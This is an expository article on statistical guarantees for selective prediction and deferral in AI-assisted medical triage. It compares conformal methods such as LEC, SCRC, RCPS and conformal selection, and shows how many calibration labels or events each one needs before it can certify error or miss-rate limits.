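| Labels | Accepted errors allowed | Hospitals above 10% | Above 15% | Above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 39% | 23% | 13% |
| 19 | 1 | 42% | 20% | 8% |
| 99 | 9 | 46% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 999 | 99 | 49% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

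As the number of labels grows, the share of hospitals above the target approaches one half, but those hospitals exceed it by less and less. The average guarantee therefore saves the most labels when a single hospital's result is least predictable.

### A limit on the average selective error

*LEC*, named after its "linear expectation constraint", aims to limit the probability that an accepted answer is wrong, taken over both the calibration set and the new case. It sorts the calibration cases by confidence and accepts the largest group of top-ranked cases for which

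errors − α × accepted cases ≤ −1

With no errors, this requires at least 1/α accepted cases, or ten at a 10% target. Each error adds another ten. The table compares this with the exact bound at δ = 10%.

| Errors among accepted cases | LEC | Exact bound, one threshold | Exact bound, 20 thresholds with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 22 | 51 |
| 1 | 20 | 38 | 72 |
| 2 | 30 | 52 | 90 |

LEC also searches every possible threshold without a correction. With a 20% target, it accepts the top 11 of the 20 invented cases in the first section, while LTT accepts none. With a 10% target, it accepts 84 cases in the 120-case example, compared with 66 for LTT with a planned start. The model is wrong on seven of those 84 (exact p-value 0.39), which is weak evidence that the true error is below 10%.

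The main experiments used far more labels. The researchers split 8,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA into 4,000 for calibration and 4,000 for testing, and repeated this 500 times. The table shows the share of each model's correct answers that the system accepted at a 5% target.

| Model | LEC | Exact bound | Simple Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 24% | none |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% | 39% | none |
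| Qwen2.5-14B | 72% | 62% | none |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 75% | 71% | 53% |
| Vicuna-7B | none | none | none |

The gain over the exact bound is three to ten percentage points in the four rows where LEC accepts anything. The exact bound already works for those four models with about 4,000 calibration questions, so the experiment doesn't test whether LEC is reliable with a few dozen labels.

The reported errors are averages over the 500 splits. On another dataset, CommonsenseQA, one model's average error was 4.97% at a 5% target. If the errors on individual splits were spread evenly around that average, almost half of the splits exceeded the target.

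*LEC* also describes a version that passes a question to a second model when the first is unsure. On CommonsenseQA at a 5% target, Qwen2.5-3B alone accepted 20.3% of questions, and adding LLaMA-3.1-8B as the second model raised this to 33.9%. Most of that gain came from using a better model, since LLaMA-3.1-8B alone accepted about 33.4%. The two thresholds also have to be calibrated together, because calibrating each model separately at the same target did not reliably keep the combined error within the limit.

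### Why the LEC theorem fails for a poor score

The limit in *LEC* can't hold for all exchangeable data, although *LEC* states that it does. Suppose a model is wrong 30% of the time, its score is unrelated to its mistakes, and the target is 10%. The top ten calibration cases are all correct with probability 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. Counting later chances to pass, the rule accepts something in about 3% of calibration sets. Because the score is unrelated to mistakes, the probability of an error given acceptance is still 30%, which is above the target.

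The proof treats the new case and the calibration cases as interchangeable after the rule has chosen a threshold, even though the rule chose it using only the calibration cases, because they had few errors above it. CRC has the same asymmetry, but its proof still holds because a higher threshold never increases the joint loss. A higher threshold can increase selective error, as an earlier section explained.

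Angelopoulos handles the problem by measuring how stable the threshold is. The rule he analyses accepts the largest group whose observed error is at most α. Let K be the largest number of places in the ranking that the threshold moves when any one case is removed from the calibration cases and the new case together. The selective error is then at most

α + 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / ((n + 1) × acceptance rate)

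The paper's formula omits the acceptance rate. The proof limits a loss averaged over all cases, so that limit must be divided by the share of cases accepted to give a limit on the error among them. The omission matters most when the model accepts few cases. With an uninformative score, the threshold stays near the top of the ranking and K stays small, so for large n the published formula would give an incorrect error limit of about α.

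In the 120-case example, this rule accepts the top 90 cases. Removing any single case moves the threshold by at most three places. If E[K] is about 3, the extra term is

2 × 0.9 × 3 / (121 × 0.75) ≈ 6 percentage points

The average error could therefore reach 16% instead of 10%. With 1,200 labels and the same K and acceptance rate, the extra term would be only 0.6 points. Angelopoulos expects K to be small when the score ranks cases reasonably well, and suggests estimating it by resampling the calibration data. The limit then depends on that estimate, which is least reliable when the calibration set is small.

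### Fixing the acceptance rate first

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (SCRC) lets the user choose the share of cases to accept, such as 70%, and sets the score threshold to match, so it doesn't have to search for a safe threshold. It then returns a set of possible labels for each accepted case and enlarges the sets until their average loss among accepted cases is within α. A larger set never increases the loss, so the CRC proof applies to the accepted cases.

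The method must treat the new case the same way as the calibration cases when it sets the threshold. The main version, SCRC-T, therefore includes the new case's score and recalculates the threshold for each new case.

Suppose m of the calibration cases are above the threshold, and a loss of 1 means that the set misses the true label. The CRC condition is

(misses + 1)/(m + 1) ≤ α

With no misses, m must be at least 1/α − 1, which is nine accepted cases at a 10% target. The paper gives the same minimum, but its formula for the number of misses allowed rounds up when it should round down. With ten accepted cases and a 10% target, the formula allows one miss, and the average miss rate can then reach 2/11, or 18%. The difference becomes negligible with thousands of cases.

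SCRC never has to defer every case, because the acceptance rate is fixed. When calibration labels are scarce, the prediction sets grow instead, and may contain every possible label. This saves a hospital's doctors little work if they have to examine every patient whose set has more than one label.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, which has ten image classes, with about 10,000 calibration images, a 70% acceptance rate and a 10% error target. A second version, SCRC-I, sets its thresholds once and limits the error with probability 1 − δ. At δ = 10%, its average error was 9.6% and its sets contained 2.4 labels on average. Reducing δ to 1% enlarged the sets by less than 1%. With this many calibration labels, the two versions performed almost identically, even though SCRC-I gives the stronger guarantee. On a dataset of eye scans with five severity levels, the sets were no smaller, averaging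 about 2.6 levels.

The two versions differ much more when there are few labels. SCRC-I uses Hoeffding-type margins for both the acceptance rate and the error. Its condition requires about 1,460 labels, even if no set misses the true label, when the acceptance rate is 70%, α = δ = 10%, and each of its two thresholds has 100 possible values.

Both versions can search for an acceptance rate that gives smaller sets, but the paper notes that its main theorem doesn't cover the result of this search.

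### Limiting errors in a batch

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) describes a method that limits either of two averages. The first is the average loss over all cases, with deferrals counted as zero. The second is the average loss per accepted case in a batch of m new cases, counted as zero if the system accepts none. When answers are either right or wrong, the first is the joint error and the second is the false discovery rate.

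For each new case, the method calculates an e-value, a number E that is never negative and satisfies

E[L × E] ≤ 1

where L is the unknown loss on that case and the outer E[ ] denotes an average. To control the joint error, the system accepts the case if its e-value is at least 1/α. For an accepted case, α × E is at least 1, so the loss L is at most α × L × E. The average of that product is at most α, so the joint error is too.

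In practice, the system accepts a new case when

(1 + total loss of the calibration cases ranked at least as safe) / (n + 1) ≤ α

This gives the same decisions as CRC, with the same minimum of nine labels at a 10% target.

From a batch of m cases, the system accepts the largest number r for which at least r cases have an e-value of m/(αr) or more. When each answer is scored only as right or wrong, no e-value can exceed n + 1, because the method allows for the new case being wrong even if there are no calibration errors. The system must therefore accept at least m/(α(n + 1)) cases or none. With 120 labels and a 10% target, this minimum is about 8% of the batch. The same share of the calibration set is about ten cases, so the smallest usable error-free group is about as large as LEC's.

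The method also works for graded losses, such as the cost of pursuing a drug candidate that turns out to be inactive. In Bai and Jin's drug-discovery example, the average cost among the selected compounds stayed below the limit. They also extend the method to populations with a different mix of case features from the calibration set, if the researchers know how much more or less common each kind of case is.

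Batch size affects what the false discovery rate means. If the batch contains one patient, the false discovery rate equals the joint error, because a loss occurs only if the system accepts that patient and is wrong. A hospital that decides about each patient on arrival therefore gets only a limit on the joint error. In very large batches, the false discovery rate comes close to the selective error.

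Yu and Liu point out that the method doesn't guarantee a minimum acceptance rate. Batches with no accepted cases count as zero error, so frequent full deferral can hide a high error in the remaining batches. The same can happen with a δ guarantee.

### Why conformal selection accepts many cases or none

Conformal selection, which accepted nothing in most of Balaji's draws, also limits the false discovery rate, but uses p-values. In the version Balaji tested, the p-value of a new case depends on the n₀ calibration errors:

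p = (1 + number of calibration errors that score at least as high) / (n₀ + 1)

A small p-value means that few known errors scored as high as the new case. The next step is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to test many hypotheses at once. It sorts the m new cases by p-value, finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at most αr/m, and accepts the r cases with the smallest p-values.

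The number of errors that score at least as high is a whole number, so every p-value is a multiple of 1/(n₀ + 1). None can be smaller than 1/(n₀ + 1), even for a case that outscores every known error. If the procedure accepts r cases, then

1/(n₀ + 1) ≤ αr/m, so r ≥ m/(α(n₀ + 1))

Suppose the calibration set contains 25 errors, the target is 10% and 100 new patients arrive. The smallest possible p-value is 1/26, or 3.85%. The procedure can't accept 38 patients, because their p-values would have to be at most 3.8%, but it can accept 39. This is the 38.5% minimum from the earlier section, 1/(0.10 × 26), rounded up to a whole patient.

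There are only two ways to reach the minimum. Either at least 38.5% of the patients outscore all 25 errors, or at least 76.9% outscore all but the highest-scoring error. If the procedure had to ignore two errors, 115% of the patients would have to outscore the other 23, which is impossible.

### Why an accurate model can be harder to certify

A more accurate model raises this minimum, because it makes fewer errors and needs a stricter target. The table sets the target at half the base error rate and gives the number of labels needed to reduce the minimum to half the batch. The last column uses another version of the p-value, which Bai and Jin describe. This version counts the same errors but divides by n + 1, where n is the size of the whole calibration set.

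| Base error rate | Target | Calibration errors needed | Labels needed, dividing by n₀ + 1 | Labels needed, dividing by n + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 19 | 95 | 19 |
| 10% | 5% | 39 | 390 | 39 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 79 | 1,580 | 79 |

Halving the base error rate roughly quadruples the number of labels needed with the errors-only version, but only doubles it with the other version. Most of the extra labels needed at the lower error rate are therefore due to the choice of p-value.

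In the 120-case example, the calibration set has 24 errors, so the errors-only version must accept at least 40% of a batch or none of it. Only the top 16 cases, or 13%, score higher than every error, so in a batch with the same spread of scores this version accepts no cases. The version that divides by n + 1 lowers the minimum to about 8% and accepts 70% of the batch, the same share as LEC.

The errors-only version is so cautious because its p-values ignore how common errors are. With a base error rate of 20% and a 10% target, it holds the false discovery rate to about 2%. The other version uses the whole error allowance, and Bai and Jin explain that it still keeps the false discovery rate within the target.

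In Balaji's experiments, the errors-only version's results depended heavily on the number of calibration errors. Qwen3.5-0.8B, the least accurate model, had about 108 errors in its calibration set and had to accept only two of 119 test problems. With the target at its base error rate, it accepted something in 79–99% of draws, depending on the signal. Qwen3-4B had about 14 errors and had to accept at least 79 of 114 problems, but it accepted nothing in virtually every draw.

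This doesn't mean that a hospital should prefer a worse model. The target for Qwen3.5-0.8B was an error rate of about 64%, which is too high to be useful in practice. A better model also tends to leave fewer errors near the top of the ranking, so correct answers can outscore them more easily.

### One hospital or many

Suppose an operator runs 200 hospitals, each with its own 19 labels, and uses CRC with a 10% target on joint error. Under the assumptions of the first table, the average joint error across the hospitals will usually be between 9% and 11%. That may be enough for an operator who cares about the total number of missed illnesses and treats similar numbers of patients at each site. But patients at about 84 of the hospitals will face a joint error above 10%, and at about 17 of those it will be above 20%.

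The averaging works only if each hospital draws its own calibration set. If the operator calibrates once and installs the same threshold everywhere, all 200 sites depend on the same draw. If their patients are alike, calibrating with 19 labels then leaves an 8% chance that the joint error is above 20% at every site.

A hospital that calibrates once is in the same position, so the guarantee with δ usually suits it better. But that guarantee doesn't limit the error when it fails, so an operator who mainly wants to limit total harm may prefer a direct limit on the average error.

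Converting an average guarantee into one that holds with confidence 1 − δ cancels the saving in labels. By Markov's inequality, if the joint error averages at most α, the chance that it exceeds a higher level t is at most α/t. To have 90% confidence that the joint error is at most 10%, the hospital would therefore need an average limit of 1%. CRC needs 99 labels for that even if it accepts no errors among them, while the exact bound needs only 22.

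## What this means for high-stakes triage

A triage system often has three options for a patient. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes them for a model that returns a prediction set.

| Prediction set | Action | What happens to the case |
|---|---|---|
| Only "low-risk" | Release | No doctor looks at it |
| Only "serious" | Flag | A doctor looks at it urgently |
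| Both labels or neither | Defer | A doctor looks at it in the normal order |

The review rate includes flagged patients as well as deferred ones, because a flagged patient also takes up a doctor's time. A system that releases 50% of patients, flags 30% and defers 20% therefore has a review rate of 50%. Counting only the deferrals would give 20%.

Flagging or deferring a healthy patient wastes some of a doctor's time. Releasing a seriously ill patient is far worse, because nobody else will check the case. An event is a patient with the condition the system must catch, and the miss rate is the share of events the system releases.

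### Low error among released patients can hide a high miss rate

Suppose 1,000 patients arrive and 20 of them are seriously ill. The model releases 800 patients, including eight of the 20. Its selective error is 8 in 800, or 1%, and its joint error is 0.8%. Both look low, but the miss rate is 40%. The three rates are linked:

miss rate = selective error × release rate / prevalence

When prevalence (the share of patients who are ill) is low, a limit on selective error allows many missed illnesses, because most released patients are healthy. Messoudi and Mansar limit selective error in content moderation, but a hospital whose main concern is missed illness should limit the miss rate instead.

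The miss rate is easier to control than selective error because its denominator, the number of events, doesn't depend on the threshold, and raising the threshold can only reduce the number of events released. RCPS and CRC can therefore both control it. They use only the labelled events, so thousands of labelled healthy patients add nothing to the guarantee.

### How many events the hospital needs

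The certification floors from the earlier sections apply here too, but they now count labelled events instead of cases. If the threshold releases none of the calibration events, the hospital needs at least

- 1/α − 1 events for CRC's guarantee on average
- ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − α)) events for a guarantee with confidence 1 − δ

*Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) gives the minimum number of calibration events for confidence 1 − δ, for any classifier that must limit its errors on one class. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) also gives the formula for thresholds that release some of the calibration events. The hospital doesn't need to correct for the number of thresholds, because the miss rate is monotone in the threshold.

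The table shows what a 1% limit on the miss rate requires if 2% of patients are events.

| Guarantee | Calibration events released | Events needed | Labelled cases needed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average | 0 | 99 | 4,950 |
| On average | 1 | 199 | 9,950 |
| δ = 5% | 0 | 299 | 14,950 |
| δ = 5% | 1 | 473 | 23,650 |
| δ = 5% | 2 | 628 | 31,400 |

A hospital that needs 99 events has only about an even chance of finding them if it labels 4,950 cases, as does one that needs 299 events and labels 14,950 cases. For a 90% chance, it would have to label about 5,600 cases to find 99 events and about 16,100 to find 299.

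Switching to another error rate, such as joint error, doesn't avoid the need for a large calibration set. At 2% prevalence, a 1% miss rate is a joint error of 0.02%, or one released event per 5,000 patients. Certifying a joint error that low with δ = 5% also takes about 15,000 labelled cases without a released event.

Collecting events separately can save a great deal of labelling. The guarantee on the miss rate needs 299 events that resemble future ones, but they don't have to come from a random sample of all patients. A hospital could take them from several years of confirmed diagnoses. But an archive contains only the illnesses somebody noticed. If doctors tended to overlook mild cases, which a model is also most likely to release, the calibration events will be too easy to catch and the certified miss rate will be too low.

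### Enough events guarantee a threshold, not a useful one

A hospital that controls selective error can collect plenty of labels and still get no certificate. If it controls the miss rate instead, it can always set the threshold just above the highest-scoring calibration event, so that none of those events is released. Once it has 299 events, it will get a certificate for a 1% limit. But if the model gives one seriously ill patient a very healthy score, the threshold will be so high that hardly anyone is released.

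The next table gives the typical share of low-risk patients released under a 1% limit, assuming normally distributed scores.

| AUC | 99 events, on average | 299 events, δ = 5% | 628 events, δ = 5% | Unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10% | 5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.90 | 26% | 15% | 21% | 30% |
| 0.95 | 45% | 31% | 38% | 50% |
| 0.98 | 67% | 53% | 61% | 72% |

A hospital whose score has an AUC of 0.80 would need to label about 15,000 cases, including 299 events, to release one in 20 low-risk patients. With an AUC of 0.95 and the same number of events, it could release nearly a third of low-risk patients.

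The earlier example with 120 labelled cases shows how much depends on the choice of error rate. It included 24 seriously ill patients, just above the 22 needed to certify a 10% miss rate at δ = 10%. With so few, the certificate allows none of them to be released, so the hospital could release only the top 16 patients. CRC allows one, so the hospital could release 49. The best certificate for selective error covered 66 patients, including three of the 24 who were seriously ill. That is an observed miss rate of 12.5%, with a 90% upper limit of about 26%.

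### The lung-cancer audit

Li and colleagues tested what happens when a hospital has very few events, which in this study are deaths. They used two existing models that predict whether a lung-cancer patient will die within two years, one from clinical data and the other from scan features. The dangerous error is to release a patient who then dies. The models came from a group of 420 patients, 60% of whom died within two years. Li and colleagues applied them to another group of 123 patients, 28 of whom (22.8%) died.

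They divided these 123 patients into three parts so that no label did two jobs:

- 31 patients to correct the scores for the lower death rate
- 31 patients to set the thresholds
- 61 patients to measure the results

The correction moved every score by the same amount on the log-odds scale, so that the average predicted risk matched the death rate in the first part. Li and colleagues repeated the random division 200 times. All 200 used the same 123 patients, so they show how much the results depend on the division but can't replace a test at another hospital.

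The main comparison was between pooled and classwise conformal prediction, both with a 10% error target. Pooled calibration sets one threshold using all the calibration patients, while classwise calibration sets a separate threshold for each outcome using only the patients who had that outcome. The table gives the results for the clinical model.

| Method | Patients sent to review | Deaths released | Death rate among released patients |
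|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, original scores | 100% | 0% | – |
| Pooled, corrected scores | 42.5% | 39.0% | 14.8% |
| Classwise | 95.6% | 1.7% | 7.6% |
| RCPS | 100% | 0% | – |

The pooled method with corrected scores was the best choice on workload alone, more than halving the number of reviews, but it released 39% of the patients who died, and at least 77% of them in the worst 5% of divisions. This was not detectable from its label coverage, which fell only from 91.7% to 91.0% after the correction.

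The model based on scans had much the same problem with or without the correction. The pooled method sent 48% of patients to review and released 41% of the patients who died, while the classwise method sent 98% to review and released 1.9% of those who died. Another method, which assumes that the two groups of patients differ only in their death rate, released 85% of the patients who died.

### Why 90% label coverage protects so few events

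A pooled method with 90% label coverage may be wrong about 100 patients in 1,000. At a prevalence of 22.8%, 228 of the 1,000 are events. Nothing prevents all 100 errors from falling on them, which leaves 128 of the 228 covered, or 56%. In general,

event coverage ≥ 1 − α/prevalence

The corrected scores gave an event coverage of 61%, not far above this minimum. If prevalence is 10% or lower, the minimum is zero. At 2% prevalence, a system could release every seriously ill patient and still have 98% label coverage.

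Most calibration patients survived, so their scores largely determine the pooled threshold. The correction lowered everyone's predicted risk, and some patients who later died fell on the wrong side of that threshold. The correction could not change the classwise decisions, because those depend only on how patients with the same outcome rank against each other.

### Too few deaths, and a weak score

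At a 10% target, the classwise method needs at least nine deaths in its calibration sample before it can release any patient without review. Samples of 31 patients contained seven deaths on average. In the 77% with fewer than nine, the method sent every patient to review. Judging from the overall averages, it must have released about a fifth of patients in the remaining samples, including 7–9% of those who died.

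Li and colleagues then enlarged the calibration set by moving patients into it from the evaluation set. They used the clinical model and 1,000 random splits for each calibration set size.

| Calibration patients | Patients left for evaluation | Chance of fewer than nine deaths | Patients sent to review | Deaths released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 61 | 77% | 95.2% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 52 | 40% | 88.9% | 4.8% |
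| 51 | 41 | 9% | 84.9% | 6.8% |
| 61 | 31 | 1% | 85.1% | 6.6% |

The paper attributes the high review rate to the shortage of deaths. That shortage explains the first two rows well, but in the last row almost every sample has enough deaths, and the method still sends 85% of patients to review. The clinical score has an AUC of only 0.69. With normally distributed scores, a model with that AUC could release only about 24% of these patients at a 10% miss rate, even with unlimited labels. The hospital would need both a better model and a calibration set that includes more deaths.

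RCPS sent every patient to human review. To limit the miss rate at α = δ = 10%, it would need 22 deaths in the calibration set, which means about 96 patients at this prevalence. That would leave six of the 28 deaths for the correction and the evaluation.

### Head CT scans with thousands of labels

The results look very different when labels are plentiful. A team at Massachusetts General Hospital used LTT with binomial bounds to sort head CT scans into high-risk, low-risk and uncertain groups, using a model that detects bleeding and other major abnormalities. The team had 9,122 consecutive scans and used 3,000 to set up the system and the rest to test it. A program extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and a senior neuroradiologist then checked them. A second set contained 827 scans that a senior neuroradiologist had labelled individually.

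The system left 14% of the test scans undecided when the targets were a positive predictive value of 90% (at least 90% of scans called high-risk are abnormal) and a negative predictive value of 95% (at least 95% of scans called low-risk are normal). With 95% for both, one version left only 4.9% undecided, though the team warned that results at such strict settings were unstable. If the system had to classify every scan, a negative predictive value of 95% would have meant a positive predictive value of only 55%.

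A radiologist still reads the high-risk scans, so only the low-risk group saves a reading, and the system did not automate 86% of the work. A negative predictive value of 95% limits selective error to 5%, but it doesn't limit the share of abnormal scans that the system releases.

Certifying that 5% limit at δ = 10% takes at least 45 released scans, so 3,000 labels were ample. Label quality was a bigger problem than label count. The system missed its target for negative predictive value on the 827 individually labelled scans. The team believes this happened because the labels taken from reports omitted some abnormalities, which made the model look safer during calibration than it was.

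Cutoffs that a neuroradiologist designed by hand were even less reliable on new data. Their positive predictive value fell from 92% on the 827 scans to 70% on the larger set.

### Acting on a diagnosis

*Act or Defer* describes StratCP, a method from Harvard's Zitnik Lab for deciding when doctors can act on a model's prediction. StratCP first selects the patients whose predictions doctors can act on, limiting the false discovery rate, which is the average share of wrong predictions among them, to 5%. It defers the other patients and gives each a set of possible labels that includes the correct one 95% of the time. It calibrates these sets using only calibration patients it would also have deferred, because deferred patients are harder to diagnose than average.

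In a test with 39 eye conditions, StratCP selected an average of 119 patients with a false discovery rate of 4.8%, while ordinary conformal prediction selected 98 with a rate of 4.0%. When the task was to identify brain tumours with an IDH gene mutation, StratCP's rate was 4.6%, but ordinary conformal prediction's was 9.6%, nearly twice the limit. Another task was to find patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, who would survive at least 18 months. StratCP was correct for 95.4% of the patients it selected, compared with 77.7% for a simple cutoff.

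These limits hold on average, so a single hospital's error may be higher. They also cover only the predictions that doctors act on. A 5% false discovery rate for "this tumour has the mutation" doesn't limit how many tumours with the mutation go undetected. For the survival task, the selected patients resemble released ones, but the limit again applies to errors among those selected, not to the miss rate.

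### Why some categories are rejected entirely

*Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (Shrestha and Kim, 2026) found that full deferral affected only some kinds of information. GPT-4.1 extracted items such as drug names and side effects from 1,000 US drug labels, and another language model judged 97.7% of the items correct. At a 5% error target, a single threshold for all the items therefore accepted everything. With a separate threshold for each section of the label, the system accepted every item about side effects, rejected 60% of those about drug interactions, and rejected all 1,954 about use in children, of which only 74% were correct.

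Shrestha and Kim also tested two models on 100 chest X-ray reports, with a 10% target. For both models, the method deferred every finding that the radiologist had described as uncertain. GPT-4.1 got 31% of these findings right and Llama-4-Maverick got 44%.

The way the system set its thresholds rules out too few labels as the explanation here. Shrestha and Kim present their method as a form of RCPS, but it omits the confidence bound and takes the lowest threshold whose observed error is within the target. This rule requires no minimum number of cases, so if the highest-scoring item in a category is correct, it can accept at least that one. It rejects everything only if some of the highest-scoring items are wrong.

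The system rejected so many items mainly because the models were as confident in many wrong answers as in correct ones. The high error rates explain only some of the rejections. With a perfect confidence score, the system would have needed to reject only 22% of the items about children, and 66% or 51% of the uncertain findings, depending on the model.

With a proper confidence bound, the uncertain findings would also have had too few labels. In the calibration half, GPT-4.1 got roughly 28 of them right and Llama-4-Maverick 26. A certificate at α = δ = 10% needs at least 22 accepted items with no errors, so at least 22 of each model's correct items would have had to score higher than every wrong one. The items about children had nearly 1,000 calibration examples, which is more than enough.

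Without the bound, the error among accepted items on the X-ray reports was 12.4% for GPT-4.1 and 13.0% for Llama-4-Maverick, both above the 10% target.

### Deferral is not free of risk

Every guarantee so far treats a deferral as harmless, but doctors make mistakes too. The number of events that the whole system misses is

events the model releases + events that reach a doctor who misses them

Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients are seriously ill and doctors miss 10% of the serious cases they see. With full deferral, the hospital misses two serious cases on average. If a model instead releases half of all patients, including 1% of the serious cases, it misses 0.2 cases on average and doctors miss another 1.98. The total rises to 2.18, but doctors have half as many patients to see. If the extra time cuts their own miss rate from 10% to below about 9.1%, the hospital misses fewer serious cases than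 with full deferral.

Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, measured how people handle deferred cases. Their system reads spinal MRI reports and defers those with uncertain predictions. They gave the 30 most uncertain of 540 test cases to 20 researchers with biomedical backgrounds. Participants who disagreed with the model saw its reasoning and could change their answer. Every participant became more accurate with this help, and on average they also did better than the model alone.

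None of the participants specialised in spinal disorders, so radiologists would probably make fewer mistakes. The study still shows why their risk shouldn't be assumed to be zero, since a deferral rule sends people the hardest cases and their accuracy depends on the information that comes with each case. A hospital that measures its doctors' miss rate on ordinary patients may underestimate their miss rate on deferred ones.

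One way to allow for this is to include the reviewer's mistakes in the error limit. *ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, 2026) does this for lung nodules, small growths visible on CT scans. A language model decided 76.5% of 955 cases, and the rest went to a specialised image model that was right 85.1% of the time overall. The combined system was 86.9% accurate. With δ = 5%, the paper's Hoeffding bound adds 8.9 percentage points for a test set of 191 cases, so an observed error of 13.1% gives an upper limit of 22%. The exact bound would give about 18%. Strictly, neither limit holds, because *ConfTriage* sets the deferral threshold using predictions from all the test sets. The reviewer was a second model, but the same calculation works for doctors if the hospital has a more reliable diagnosis to check them against.

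Deferral can also cause delay and expense. For suspected glioma, deferring means ordering molecular tests instead of relying on the microscope image. *From predictions to error-controlled decisions* (Jin, Moon and Zitnik) estimates that avoiding those tests would save about 8.7 days of laboratory time and $1,650 for each patient with the most common type of glioblastoma. Across the United States, the financial savings would be about $12.5 million a year. These projections assume that the model's diagnosis can replace the tests.

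None of these studies measured how a doctor's miss rate changes with the number of cases to read. The hospital in the example would need to measure this itself, because it determines whether the hospital gains or loses from automation.

### Is full deferral a safe default?

The argument for full deferral is that doctors still see every patient, as they did before the model arrived, and no one goes home because of a threshold with weak evidence behind it. The lung-cancer audit supports this view, because the only methods that substantially reduced the number of reviews also released about 40% or more of the patients who died.

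This holds only if the hospital still has enough doctors to see everyone. If it has cut staff because it expected the model to handle half the cases, deferring every case creates a queue, and some seriously ill patients will wait longer than they would have without the model.

Full deferral can also do harm by withholding a model that would have helped. It looks the same whether the model is bad or is good but has too few calibration labels. A hospital that treats these two situations alike may never collect the labels needed to tell them apart.

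When no threshold qualifies, a manager who has already paid for a model may pick one anyway. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, measured this risk with five models that answer questions about medical images. They compared three kinds of threshold under a 20% error limit, across different models, datasets and confidence scores.

| Threshold | Times the test error exceeded 20% |
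|---|---|
| Accept any answer with a confidence of 0.8 or more | 12 of 28 |
| Lowest threshold with an observed error of 20% or less | 14 of 36 |
| Certified with LTT | 1 of 20 |

No threshold could be certified at a 5% limit. A hospital with that target would have had to choose between deferring every case and using a threshold with no guarantee. The table shows how often such thresholds failed even at a much looser limit.

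As a middle course, the hospital can let the model flag patients but not release any. Every patient still sees a doctor, and the model only changes the order. This still carries risk, because a serious case that the model fails to flag waits longer. The doctors' diagnoses also supply the labels that the hospital needs for a certificate.

### Planning before labelling

A hospital can work out most of this before paying for any labels. Balaji recommends using the certification floor and the score's AUC to plan how many labels to collect. For triage, the plan has five steps.

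The hospital should first choose which error to limit. This is the miss rate if its main concern is missed illness, or the selective error if it wants to tell released patients how likely they are to be ill. At the same time, the hospital should choose α and δ and decide whether an average guarantee is enough.

**2. The hospital should estimate the prevalence.** Past records usually give a reasonable figure. The hospital should count patients, not scans or questions, because several results from one patient are not independent evidence. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues wrongly treated five models' answers to the same question as independent, one score appeared to certify 26.9% of answers, but the correct figure was 6.0%.

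**3. Calculating the number of events.** The minimum allows no released events, so it is better to plan for a few. The table is for a hospital with 20,000 patients a year, 2% of them seriously ill, and a score with an AUC of 0.90. It assumes δ = 5%, two released calibration events and normally distributed scores.

| Limit on the miss rate | Events needed | Time to collect them | Low-risk patients released | Serious cases released per year, at the limit |
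|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61 | 2 months | 54% | 40 |
| 5% | 124 | 4 months | 42% | 20 |
| 1% | 628 | 19 months | 21% | 4 |

The fourth step is to forecast the result. For the miss rate, the firing probability is the chance of finding enough events. To have a 90% chance of finding 124 events, this hospital should plan to label about 6,900 patients, rather than the 6,200 that would yield 124 on average. It then has to decide whether the share of patients released is worth the effort. For selective error, the simulation that Balaji uses to choose a starting threshold gives a rough forecast of the firing probability.

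The forecast should also cover how the hospital divides its labels between setting the threshold and retraining the confidence score. With 500 labelled questions about radiology images, Khanmohammadi and colleagues could certify 48.7% of one model's answers when they used every label to set the threshold, but only 5.1% when they used half the labels for retraining. With 1,000 questions and all five models together, retraining raised the certified share from 6.8% to 37.6%. The best split depends on the number of labels and on how good the score already is.

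If the forecast is poor, the hospital can look for events in older records, improve the score, accept a higher α or δ, or release no one and use the model only for flagging. It can legitimately change α or δ at this stage because nobody has seen the results. Once the labels are in, loosening the limit until a threshold passes is another search for a favourable outcome. The hospital should therefore write down, before labelling starts, the limit, the number of events, the date when labelling stops, and what it will do if it gets no certificate.
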